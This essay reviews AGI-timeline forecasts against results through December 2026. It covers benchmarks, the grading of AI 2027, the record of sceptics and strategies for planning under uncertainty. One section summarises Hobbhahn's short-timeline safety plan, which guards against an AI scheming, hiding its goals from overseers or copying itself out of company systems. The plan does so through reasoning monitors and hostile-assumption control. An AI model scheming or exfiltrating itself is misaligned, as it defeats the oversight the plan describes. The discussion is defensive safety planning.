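Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) sets out the slowest path to AGI he could make a good argument for, leaving aside catastrophes and deliberate pauses, and the fastest he could describe "with a straight face". He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs.

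On the slow path, reasoning models keep getting better scores, but only on well-defined problems with clear answers. Tasks that take people more than a few hours are especially hard for them. Agents disappoint in 2025, and pundits are still announcing the "Year of the Agent" well past 2030. Further progress needs breakthroughs as big as reasoning models, which come only every few years, and AI only doubles the speed of the researchers looking for them. By 2035 AI is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but it has not fundamentally changed society.

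On Newman's fast path, AI companies generate their own training data, so computing power can make up for shortages of data and researchers. AI becomes far better than people at packaged problems in mathematics and code while still weak at setting research agendas, and companies get past this weakness by running enormous numbers of experiments. Agents have mixed success in 2025 and spread widely in 2026. Even on this path, Newman had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028. Going from GPT-4 to o3 had taken about two years and one major breakthrough, and he thought AGI needed several more breakthroughs.

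If the world was on the fast path, he expected major progress on many of his signs in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

| Sign | Evidence by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning improves, and not only in mathematics and code | Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, went from 2% to 94%; gains elsewhere were later and smaller | Met in mathematics and code, partly elsewhere |
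| AI handles messy work that doesn't fit in a chat window | Claude Fable 5 completed every part of only about 3% of the month-long office tasks in AA-Briefcase | Mostly not met |
| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and is harder to trick | Programmers leave agents to work alone; AI shop managers still make expensive mistakes | Partly met |
| People widely use agents that can plan over several hours | Very wide use in programming, much less elsewhere | Met in programming |
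| People give AI longer and longer real tasks | Agents finish software projects that would take a person months, if the results are easy to check | Met in some software |
| AI spreads beyond enthusiasts and fits in like a new employee | AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, with no large effect on employment | Not met |
| A larger model is better at many things at once, preferably by the end of 2025 | GPT-4.5 disappointed in 2025; Claude Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's trend in 2026 | Late, if met |
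| Spending on data centres keeps multiplying | About $600 billion of investment in 2026, with computing power tripling each year | Met |
| A new technique as important as reasoning models appears every year | No widely recognised example | Not seen |

By Newman's rule, progress so far does not count as the fast path, because too many of the signs are missing or only partly present. But some of the slow path's most specific claims were also wrong. Agents took off in 2026 rather than after 2030, and tasks longer than a few hours were not a serious barrier in software. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI has also made researchers there several times as productive, more than the doubling predicted in the slow path. Late 2026 looks most like the middle stage of the fast path, with AI superhuman at self-contained problems and unreliable at most other things.

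The results differ much more by type of work than by sign. Software looks like the fast path, while most other work looks like the slow one. Newman didn't think slow adoption would count against a fast path unless it also held back AI development. Software matters most for AI development, so the pattern favours short timelines to automated AI research more than short timelines to AGI in his sense.

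AI performance on messy work is the hardest sign to score. In April 2026 Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, judged that AI's time horizon on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Naam later estimated a gap of more than thirtyfold between inferred benchmark horizons and the companies' own figures. Wiblin lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI, and evidence from 2026 did little to settle it.

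### A missing breakthrough

Newman suspected that AGI would need a breakthrough in continual learning, or learning on the job, which Patel also found missing. Newman's example was an AI that gets better at selling a product after 500 sales pitches. This ability had not clearly appeared by December 2026, but agents improved enormously without it. Claude Code, a coding agent, was bringing in $500 million a year in September 2025 and, according to the AI Futures Project, more than $2.5 billion a year by April 2026.

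Coding agents may need continual learning less than other workers do, because most of what they need to know about a project is in the code, and tests quickly reveal their mistakes. Models have also become better at learning within a single long task. Cotra reports on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game Pokémon Red in May after months of play, while Claude Fable finished a similar game in June in about 50 hours. She considers games a good test of whether an agent can try things out and improve over several hours. Fable might not remember what it learned when it starts its next game, so learning within a task is only a partial substitute for continual learning.

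The lack of continual learning was therefore a poor predictor of how agents would progress, and it is weaker evidence against short timelines than it seemed in January 2025. It may still be a good explanation for AI's slow progress in offices. A breakthrough might also have happened in secret, since outsiders can't count techniques that companies don't describe. OpenAI announced its reasoning models, but Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress.

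### How fast the world is moving through *AI 2027*

Newman's signs have no numbers, so scoring them takes a lot of judgment. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to make the scenario in *AI 2027* as concrete and quantitative as possible, so it is easier to grade.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) gave each of 15 numerical predictions a multiplier for the pace of progress. A multiplier of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. If the scenario reached some level after six months and the world took eight, the multiplier would be 0.75. The group then sorted the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave an overall pace of roughly 65% of the scenario's.

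Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Counting every prediction equally raises the mean to 75% and the median to 84%. The group preferred to weight the categories because it considers computing power less central than what AI can do with it. That is reasonable, but with different weights the headline figure could easily have been ten or twenty points higher.

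The individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix problems in real software projects, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Time horizons grew at the pace of a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace in the group's originally published graph, which contained an error.

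The lowest score, 17%, was for AI's effect on the speed of AI research. In comments on Newman's blog, Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the effect at the scenario's starting date. The speed-up was well below the prediction, but it was growing at nearly the predicted rate. To use invented numbers, suppose they thought the speed-up was 1.2 at the start and predicted 1.5 by now, but it was really 1.05 at the start and is now 1.25. It has then risen by 0.05 of an expected 0.3, or 17%, measured from the mistaken starting point, but by 0.2, or 67%, measured from the true one.

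By July the overall pace was about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. Part of the rise from 65% to 75% came from dropping the old benchmark predictions, including the poor result on SWE-bench, and some of the predictions about computing power. The rise therefore does not by itself show that AI sped up.

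The group converts a pace into a date by stretching the scenario's calendar. In *AI 2027*, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence happens 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that becomes 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

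This method assumes that the world is following the same path at a different speed. One of Newman's readers objected that *AI 2027* is two stories, one in which things carry on fairly normally until early 2027 and one in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. Accurate predictions in the first story are weak evidence for the second. Newman had similarly argued that, until very strong AI arrives, people who expect explosive progress make much the same predictions as people who don't. Lifland replied that some evidence would distinguish the two views earlier, but worried that people wouldn't change their minds until the evidence was obvious and conclusive.

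The multiplier also leaves out everything the scenario predicted in words. Its description of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was very close to what happened. Its description of mid-2026 was further off, because China did not merge its AI projects into one national effort. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead at the end of 2025 was about zero to two months. A close race could affect how companies behave as much as a few months' difference in capability would.

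An average over past progress can also hide a change of pace. In February, the speed-up of AI research was the prediction on which the scenario did worst. By November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Other measures are still behind. On a typical path at *AI 2027*'s speed, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, had a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The horizon would have to double about every 51 days from there to match that path, compared with the 89 days METR had measured.

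### Benchmarks were easier to predict than their effects

At the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict the year, and 421 people did. Most of those with experience in AI had worked in it for five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

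| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

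The respondents forecast benchmark results well but did much worse on AI's effects in the world. They predicted barely half of the AI companies' actual revenue and more than three times the actual level of public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of AI's help with biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did.

Because the benchmark forecasts were about right, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarked that AI would "naively" seem to be on track for the respondents' median date of 2030 for human-level AI. The qualifier is warranted because people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did as well as people who expected it sooner, so the results favour neither group's timelines. Epoch explains that someone may have long timelines because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they expect fast progress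 but think benchmarks mean little. Lifland and Erdil disagree mainly about how much benchmarks mean, which benchmark scores can't resolve.

Forecasters less immersed in AI were too cautious about benchmarks as well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants in its large 2022 tournament underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters underestimated it most. Todd found the same ordering of groups when he scored more recent forecasts. AI company leaders were the only group he found too optimistic, and only slightly. Their six-month predictions would have worked fairly well as predictions for the next six to eighteen months.

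Todd also scored his own forecasts from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025. He forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. He also forecast 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He was more optimistic than most of the panel about both benchmarks.

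One of his mistakes was to think in percentage points. When a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, the odds of solving a problem are a better guide, and going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. On FrontierMath, the score went from 2% to 41% in 2025, which raised the odds about 34-fold, and the odds rose about 23-fold more in the first nine months of 2026. That growth is rapid but fairly steady. But OpenAI had announced a score of 24% for o3 just before 2025 began. Counting from that score, the odds only doubled in 2025, before the 23-fold rise in 2026. Whether the benchmark shows a steady trend or a sharp acceleration therefore depends on which model one starts from.

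### Almost nobody predicted the mathematics

Forecasters were most wrong about unsolved problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This Millennium problem, about the distribution of prime numbers, was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) gives the Erdős unit distance conjecture as another example from that year.

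A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a problem of this kind, and their median answer was about 2054, 28 years too late. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over fifteen years, and it happened within the first year. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

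Todd says he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those on FrontierMath, and problems that need new ideas. Many people with long timelines have relied on that gap. In mathematics, the gap was much smaller than they thought. Anyone whose forecast depended on AI being unable to produce new ideas should now have shorter timelines.

How much shorter timelines should be depends on whether other work is like mathematics. In January 2026 Cotra made ten predictions for the year, in pairs. She gave AI an 80% chance of doing the easier task in each pair and a 20% chance of doing the harder one. By August AI had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that a computer could check. Cotra judged that progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations. But she could find no clear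 case of an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and a wedding with 100 guests was far beyond any AI. Overall, AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

Cotra warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Nearly every forecast in this field has the same problem. A good forecasting question needs a clear answer, and AI training works best on tasks that have one, so scorable questions will tend to make AI look more advanced than it is in general.

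### How the sceptics did

Thane Ruthenis made an unusually testable argument for scepticism in *A Bear Case*, published in March 2025. He mainly claimed that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI.

| Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Larger models will bring only subtle improvements | Seemed right when GPT-5 came out, but much less so in 2026 |
| Reinforcement learning won't spread far beyond work that is easy to check | Mostly right in 2025; less clear in 2026, when models improved at designing experiments |
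| Agents will keep breaking down on complex software | Wrong where the results are easy to check |
| AI will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Too early by about nine months |
| Reports of AI making discoveries by itself will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics |
| Language models will still be just useful tools in the 2030s | Undecided |

Ruthenis considered FrontierMath "not that difficult" and expected AI to solve it sooner than it did. He expected scores to rise quickly but was sceptical about what they mean. To his credit, he also named in advance a result that would undermine his view. If AI solved mathematics, he wrote, he could not estimate the consequences, and "it might invalidate the rest of my predictions". AI has not solved all of mathematics, but the results of 2026 are closer to that outcome than to his forecast.

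Ruthenis also argued that language models can solve only problems whose solutions are in their training data, and close neighbours of those. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collects mathematicians' first responses to the problems OpenAI solved in October. One of them, Roman Sauer, found a trick of his own in the solutions to two almost unrelated problems. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Although it was already published and Sauer had used it many times, he called the solutions "deeply creative". If combining known methods can lead that far from where they started, the limit Ruthenis described matters little in mathematics, though it might still matter in work where nobody has written the methods down.

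Even in his bear case, Ruthenis guessed that AGI was 5 to 15 years away. He thought someone would find the missing ideas, probably in the 2030s. He disagreed with people who had ten-year timelines more about how AGI would arrive than about when.

Narrower sceptical predictions have also had mixed results. Jessica Taylor predicted in 2023 that AI would still fail at some word puzzle that people find easy. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she marks that prediction as false and says she underestimated reasoning models in particular. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI still won't write good books or respected articles by the end of that year. That prediction is doing better so far, since Cotra still described AI agents' writing as poor in August 2026.

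Optimists' predictions can also be judged too early. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of that name, rated AI revenue as far below the essay's figure of about $100 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that rate in July. The scorecard left open the essay's main prediction, that AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

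### Early, late and misleading signs

The signs that moved early were mostly closely related to AI research and software. Programmers' use of agents and AI companies' revenue both rose steeply months before anyone outside those companies could confirm that AI research had sped up. Tests of research judgement such as TasteVal may give even earlier signs, since they measure a skill that AI needs before it can take over research. Capital spending also moves early, but only a fall would help tell the two paths apart, because companies on Newman's slow path also spend heavily for years before they pull back.

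Employment, productivity and adoption outside software are late signs, because AI could automate its own research before most firms reorganise to use it. Public concern also seems to be a late sign, so people who wait for voters to become alarmed may get very little warning. Both the AI Digest forecasters and *AI 2027* predicted that concern would rise much sooner than it did, and Lifland and colleagues call this their biggest error.

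Other signs were misleading in 2025 and 2026:

- SWE-bench Verified fell short of its forecasts in 2025, the year that ended with programmers handing whole projects to agents.
- The reception of a single model, such as GPT-5, depended heavily on its name and on which model people had used before.
- Continual learning did not arrive, and agents became useful without it.
- The mathematical results are extraordinary, but an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might still not be able to organise a wedding.

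### What would now count against short timelines

Forecasters with short timelines can now name fairly specific disappointments. Each of the following would be a reason to think transformative AI is less likely to arrive by about the end of 2031, though the thresholds are matters of judgement.

- **The trend slows.** The leading models gain fewer than about 8 points on Epoch's index over a full year, compared with 14 recently and 6 before reasoning models.
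- **The speed-up fades.** A repeat of METR's assessment in late 2027 finds Anthropic progressing at less than 1.3 times its old pace, or other leading companies still measure no speed-up of their own.
- **Research judgement stalls.** AI in late 2027 still can't come close to a recent human training method that it hasn't seen. The best result in Epoch's 2026 test was 15% of the human method's gain.
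- **Messy work stays out of reach.** AI completes fewer than one in ten AA-Briefcase tasks at the end of 2027, however well it does at mathematics and code.
- **Real work doesn't follow the benchmarks.** OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon, about 12 minutes by Naam's figures, is still under an hour at the end of 2027.
- **Customers lose interest.** The leading companies' combined revenue less than doubles in a year while chip rents fall, so that a shortage of chips can't be the reason.
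- **Investors pull back.** Companies cut spending on data centres before AI has automated much of their research.
- **A firm date passes.** No Superhuman AI Researcher exists by the end of 2028, a year after the AI Futures Project now expects one.

The first three signs bear most directly on whether AI will automate its own research. The fourth and fifth would delay transformative AI more than they would delay automated research, unless the messy work turned out to include choosing what to research.

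No single sign would be decisive. A result twice as probable under long timelines as under short ones would lower a forecaster's probability of short timelines from 50% to 33%, and a second, equally strong and independent result would lower it to 20%. But several of these signs would probably fail together. If AI stayed bad at messy work, for example, both AA-Briefcase and OpenAI's internal figure would show it, and a forecaster who counted them as separate evidence would revise too far.

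## How concerned to be, and how to plan

Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by 2029 fell from 25% to 15% during 2025, then rose to 26% by April 2026. Ministries and PhD students can't change their plans that quickly. Whether they should want to depends on how worrying transformative AI is and, separately, on how much they would lose by waiting.

### Concern and urgency

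Concern is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. Urgency is how much people lose by waiting to act. Both can stay high even when transformative AI becomes less likely to arrive soon.

Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would arrive before 2029 by ten percentage points and moved five of those points to the next four years. His total probability of arrival by the start of 2033 therefore fell from 50% to 45%. If AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, the expected danger over that period fell by only a tenth. If arrival before 2029 would be twice as dangerous as later arrival, because nobody would be ready, the expected danger fell by a fifth.

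How urgent it is to start a project depends on when the project would finish. In the first section's invented forecast, the chance that transformative AI has arrived is 48% by the end of year 5 and 55% by the end of year 6. A five-year project therefore has a 52% chance of finishing in time if it starts now and a 45% chance if it starts next year, so waiting a year reduces its expected value by about 13%. That loss comes entirely from the 7% chance of arrival in year 6. If a quiet year made the forecaster move some probability from year 2 to year 6, early arrival would be less likely, but waiting would reduce the project's expected value by more.

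A lower chance that transformative AI will arrive soon should reduce concern if the reason for it also makes transformative AI less likely at any date, or less dangerous. If AI turned out to speed up research very little, people would have more time to notice and correct mistakes. The lower chance should make safety work less urgent if that work will be easier later, or if it only helps when transformative AI comes early. For example, some safety tests designed for today's models will be useless on the models of 2035.

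Helen Toner's essay on long timelines explains why forecasters who disagree about dates can still agree about preparing. Before ChatGPT, according to Toner, one side wanted to start on safety research, international agreement about which systems are too dangerous to build, and better security at AI companies, because these could take decades. The other side thought advanced AI was so distant that the effort would be wasted. Toner considers that disagreement reasonable, but it made sense only while "long" meant thirty years or more. Today's long forecasts are ten or twenty years, which would once have been a reason to start early.

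One commenter on the essay objected that long timelines have shortened mainly in technology circles. Someone had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they laughed and said it wouldn't happen in their lifetimes. The objection matters more for planning than for forecasting, because laws and budgets need support from people outside those circles.

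### A choice between two plans

Suppose an organisation can follow one of two plans, with invented pay-offs. Plan A, perhaps a rush to protect AI companies against theft, is worth 10 if transformative AI comes early and 2 if it comes late. Plan B, perhaps training a new generation of researchers, is worth 1 if AI comes early and 6 if it comes late. If p is the chance of early arrival, their expected values are:

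plan A = 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

plan B = 1p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 5p

The two are equal when 13p = 4, which makes p about 31%.

| Chance of early arrival | Value of plan A | Value of plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.2 | 5.25 | B |
| 25% | 4.0 | 4.75 | B |
| 31% | 4.5 | 4.5 | Tie |
| 40% | 5.2 | 4.0 | A |

The organisation should keep its plan if the probability of early arrival falls from 25% to 15%, but switch if it rises from 25% to 40%. If "early" means before 2029, an organisation that followed Greenblatt's estimates would have kept to plan B throughout 2025 and the spring of 2026. One that follows the AI Futures Project's November forecasts should be on plan A.

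Switching plans also wastes work. If that loss is worth 1 point, an organisation on plan B should switch only if the chance of early arrival rises above 38%, and one on plan A only if it falls below 23%. Between those figures, each should keep its current plan, even though one of them would choose differently if it were starting fresh. Most swings in published forecasts during 2025 and 2026 are small enough to fit inside a band like this for some organisation.

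### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Toby Ord argues that most people shouldn't try to decide whether timelines are short or long. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and most of them give wide ranges themselves. For example, Ord uses Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own range for transformative AI runs from three to a hundred years away, with a median of 2038.

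Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential terms. The forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Someone who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have about a two in three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

Officials could make two mistakes when faced with such a wide range of forecasts. One is to pick whichever forecast suits them, since experts consider it credible. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until there is only time for knee-jerk measures.

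If transformative AI comes late, the world will also have changed by then. By 2035, Ord suggests, a burst bubble may have wiped out today's leading AI companies, unemployment may be in double digits, and American export controls may have pushed China to build a better chip industry of its own. Plans that rely on particular companies or officials will have lost much of their value. Ord would therefore spend less effort following daily news about which company is ahead, and would be slower to compromise on values to please whoever is in charge now.

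The chance that transformative AI arrives soon reduces the value of slow projects less than people tend to assume. A book takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an effect. Ord thinks there is about a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stay with it in about half of cases, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

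The calculation is right, but its result depends heavily on the forecast. For someone who gives a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, the book keeps only half its value, and a quicker project 60% as good would be better. The case for slow projects is weaker still for the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless society takes years to change after that.

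### Hobbhahn's call for a short-timeline plan

Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research wanted much more detailed preparation for short timelines. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) argued that AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. That was his median estimate, but he thought anyone who gives such a scenario more than a 10% chance should agree that somebody needs a plan for it.

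He imagined an AI company saying that it fully expected AGI by 2027 and would follow his plan, as long as the plan didn't delay it by more than three months. He assumed no great scientific advances in safety and no major treaties or laws. He set two minimum goals. One was that nobody could steal the model and the model couldn't copy itself out of the company's systems. The other was that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research wasn't scheming successfully, that is, pursuing its own goals while hiding them from the people who rely on its work.

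Much of the plan is about supervising an AI that might be scheming. Current models write out much of their reasoning in words, and Hobbhahn wanted companies to keep it that way, even if this made models twice as expensive for ordinary uses and up to five times as expensive where the stakes are high. Other programs would monitor both the reasoning and the actions. If the reasoning became unreadable, companies would need methods that work even when they assume the AI is hostile. He also suggested searching 100 million real model responses for signs of scheming. He considered these measures basic safeguards, with others still to be added.

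One commenter on the LessWrong page of *What's the short timeline plan?* said the plan assumes that governments stay out. A plan built around government would look very different, with much closer official oversight of AI development, less racing between companies and major improvements in security.

Hobbhahn's basic argument seems right, and it still applies when forecasts lengthen. If a 10% chance is enough to require a plan, the fall in Greenblatt's estimate to 15% in August 2025 was no reason to stop writing one. Writing a plan also takes little effort compared with carrying it out. Hobbhahn's argument is less helpful for deciding how much money and how many careers should go into preparing for early dates, because slower work competes for both.

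### Whether effort counts for more if AI comes early

In the first reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter accepts that timelines are uncertain but still thinks most people should focus on short ones. The commenter gives about a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five, but argues mainly from leverage, or how much difference a given amount of effort makes. Work is easier to aim at a world that resembles today's, and fewer people will have worked on the problem if transformative AI arrives early. Early arrival is also more dangerous, and the commenter thinks effort usually does more good where the danger is greater.

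Leverage, or how much a given effort achieves, can matter as much as the forecast. If all effort counts for twice as much when AI comes early, plan A is worth 20 in that case and plan B is worth 2. The two plans are then equally good when the chance of early arrival is 18%, rather than 31%. An organisation that puts that chance at 25% should now choose plan A. If its estimate falls to 15%, it should switch to plan B, whereas before the same fall made no difference to its choice.

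The same reply argues that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while slow work seldom helps if AI comes early. If that made plan A worth 4 instead of 2 in the late case, and the other pay-offs kept their original values, the plans would again tie at about an 18% chance of early arrival.

In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on early-arrival scenarios is more concrete and more neglected, and that it helps society at the time when society is least prepared. He also thought governments still gave early arrival too little weight. But he rejected the general advice to work only on things that produce results within a year or two, and preferred that different people specialise in different arrival dates.

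Short timelines could also reduce leverage. If AI comes in two years, companies and governments may have too little time to act on advice, and new researchers may have no time to become good. The first reply expresses most sympathy for a different objection, that work on making the future better, rather than just avoiding disaster, may have more leverage if AI comes late. Nobody has measured any of this. A forecaster can check an estimate of AI progress against next year's models, but has no comparable test of how much a year of safety work is worth in 2028 compared with 2040.

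### Slow work that nobody funds

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks people trying to reduce the risk from AI already put too much effort into preparing for AGI to arrive early. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he put a 3% to 10% chance on AGI in the following ten to fifteen years, with a median of around 2075, though he says he barely trusts these numbers. He thought AGI needed several more deep ideas about intelligence, and that language models mostly learn what is already in their data.

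The mathematical results of 2026 count against that last claim, and so against his dates, but his argument about funding doesn't depend on those dates. If everyone agrees about when AGI will come, even correctly, each funder pays for the same few top-ranked projects. A project that would help in thirty years but not in ten gets nothing, even if the first dollar spent on it would do far more good than the thousandth spent on a top-ranked project. People also stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect anyone to pay for them, and funders conclude that no good ones exist.

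The two plans can show how large this error might be. Let each plan now stand for a whole field of work, and suppose its value grows with the square root of the money spent, so that four times the money does twice as much good. With the original pay-offs, the best way to divide a fixed budget is:

| Chance of early arrival | Share for plan A | Share for plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 27% | 73% |
| 25% | 41% | 59% |
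| 40% | 63% | 37% |

If each funder picked the better plan, plan A would get nothing at 25% and everything at 40%. A sensible division of the total budget would change much less. A fall from 25% to 15%, which should not lead an individual organisation to change plans, should shift about a seventh of it.

Benson-Tilsen and the AI researcher Abram Demski debated timelines in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. Demski gave about a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029, but admitted that his median was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen and only years away after talking to Kokotajlo. Many people's forecasts probably shift in the same way, which is a good reason not to rebuild a plan around the latest one.

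Ord and one of his readers disagree about whether current work leans too far toward expecting transformative AI early or late. Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date. The reader replied that many researchers working on problems other than controlling AI assume, without saying so, that they will have time to finish, and almost never consider what would happen if they didn't. Both could be right about different kinds of work.

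### Why no alarm may sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there would be no clear sign that it was time to act. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which students answered a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those seated with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time.

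Yudkowsky thinks the students were more afraid of looking foolish than of wasting effort. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

He expected signs of AGI to stay ambiguous, because people can always explain an impressive result in another way. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Experts can't be relied on for warning either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. People far from the leading project know even less than someone like Wright, and a researcher at the leading project will always find the work hard, because the company pays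 researchers to work on the hard parts.

Yudkowsky once asked a conference panel that had agreed AGI was very distant to name the least impressive thing AI would certainly not do in the next two years. After a silence, two panelists tentatively answered. He concluded that confidence about distant dates didn't come from a real model of progress. His question was a fair test, and Newman, Cotra and others have since made the kind of prediction he asked for.

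MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quoted Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, warning that people who wait for agreement will act, at best, when it is "too late to help much". Events in 2026 support his view that disagreement would persist. Some forecasters accepted METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, while others looked for different explanations. Google DeepMind reported a steady trend in the same season.

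He thought that saying AGI was ten years away would remain embarrassing until very shortly before it arrived. The heads of several AI companies now give much shorter dates in public, and ordinary newspapers report them, so either he was less right about this or AGI is close. People can talk about AGI without looking foolish, but they still haven't agreed on what to do about it.

As a remedy, one reader of the essay suggested that people could perhaps choose some fairly arbitrary advance in AI beforehand and train themselves to respond to it. The reader reasoned that people leave a building when the alarm rings partly because they have practised since childhood.

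### Anthropic's trigger

AI companies have tried something close to this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists capability levels that call for stronger protection. Anthropic reaches the level for automated AI research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for at most five times the cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic sees or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to still faster progress. The policy defines the doubling by its results, so doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. If a normal year multiplies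 effective compute by 9, with threefold gains from both chips and algorithms, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81.

In early November, Anthropic told investors in its share-listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who quotes the filing, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic already has. METR had been more cautious, calling this plausible for July's models, and it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

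There is a good case for Cotra's reading. METR's best estimate is about 2, and the rule requires only that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, which is easier to show than that AI alone doubled the pace. The company could still meet the threshold if AI by itself had made progress 1.7 times as fast. But METR also considered 1.3 a realistic possibility, and Anthropic has to compare the new rate with its fastest earlier period, not an average one. Nobody can measure the speedup to within 30%, so a threshold at exactly 2 is very hard to apply.

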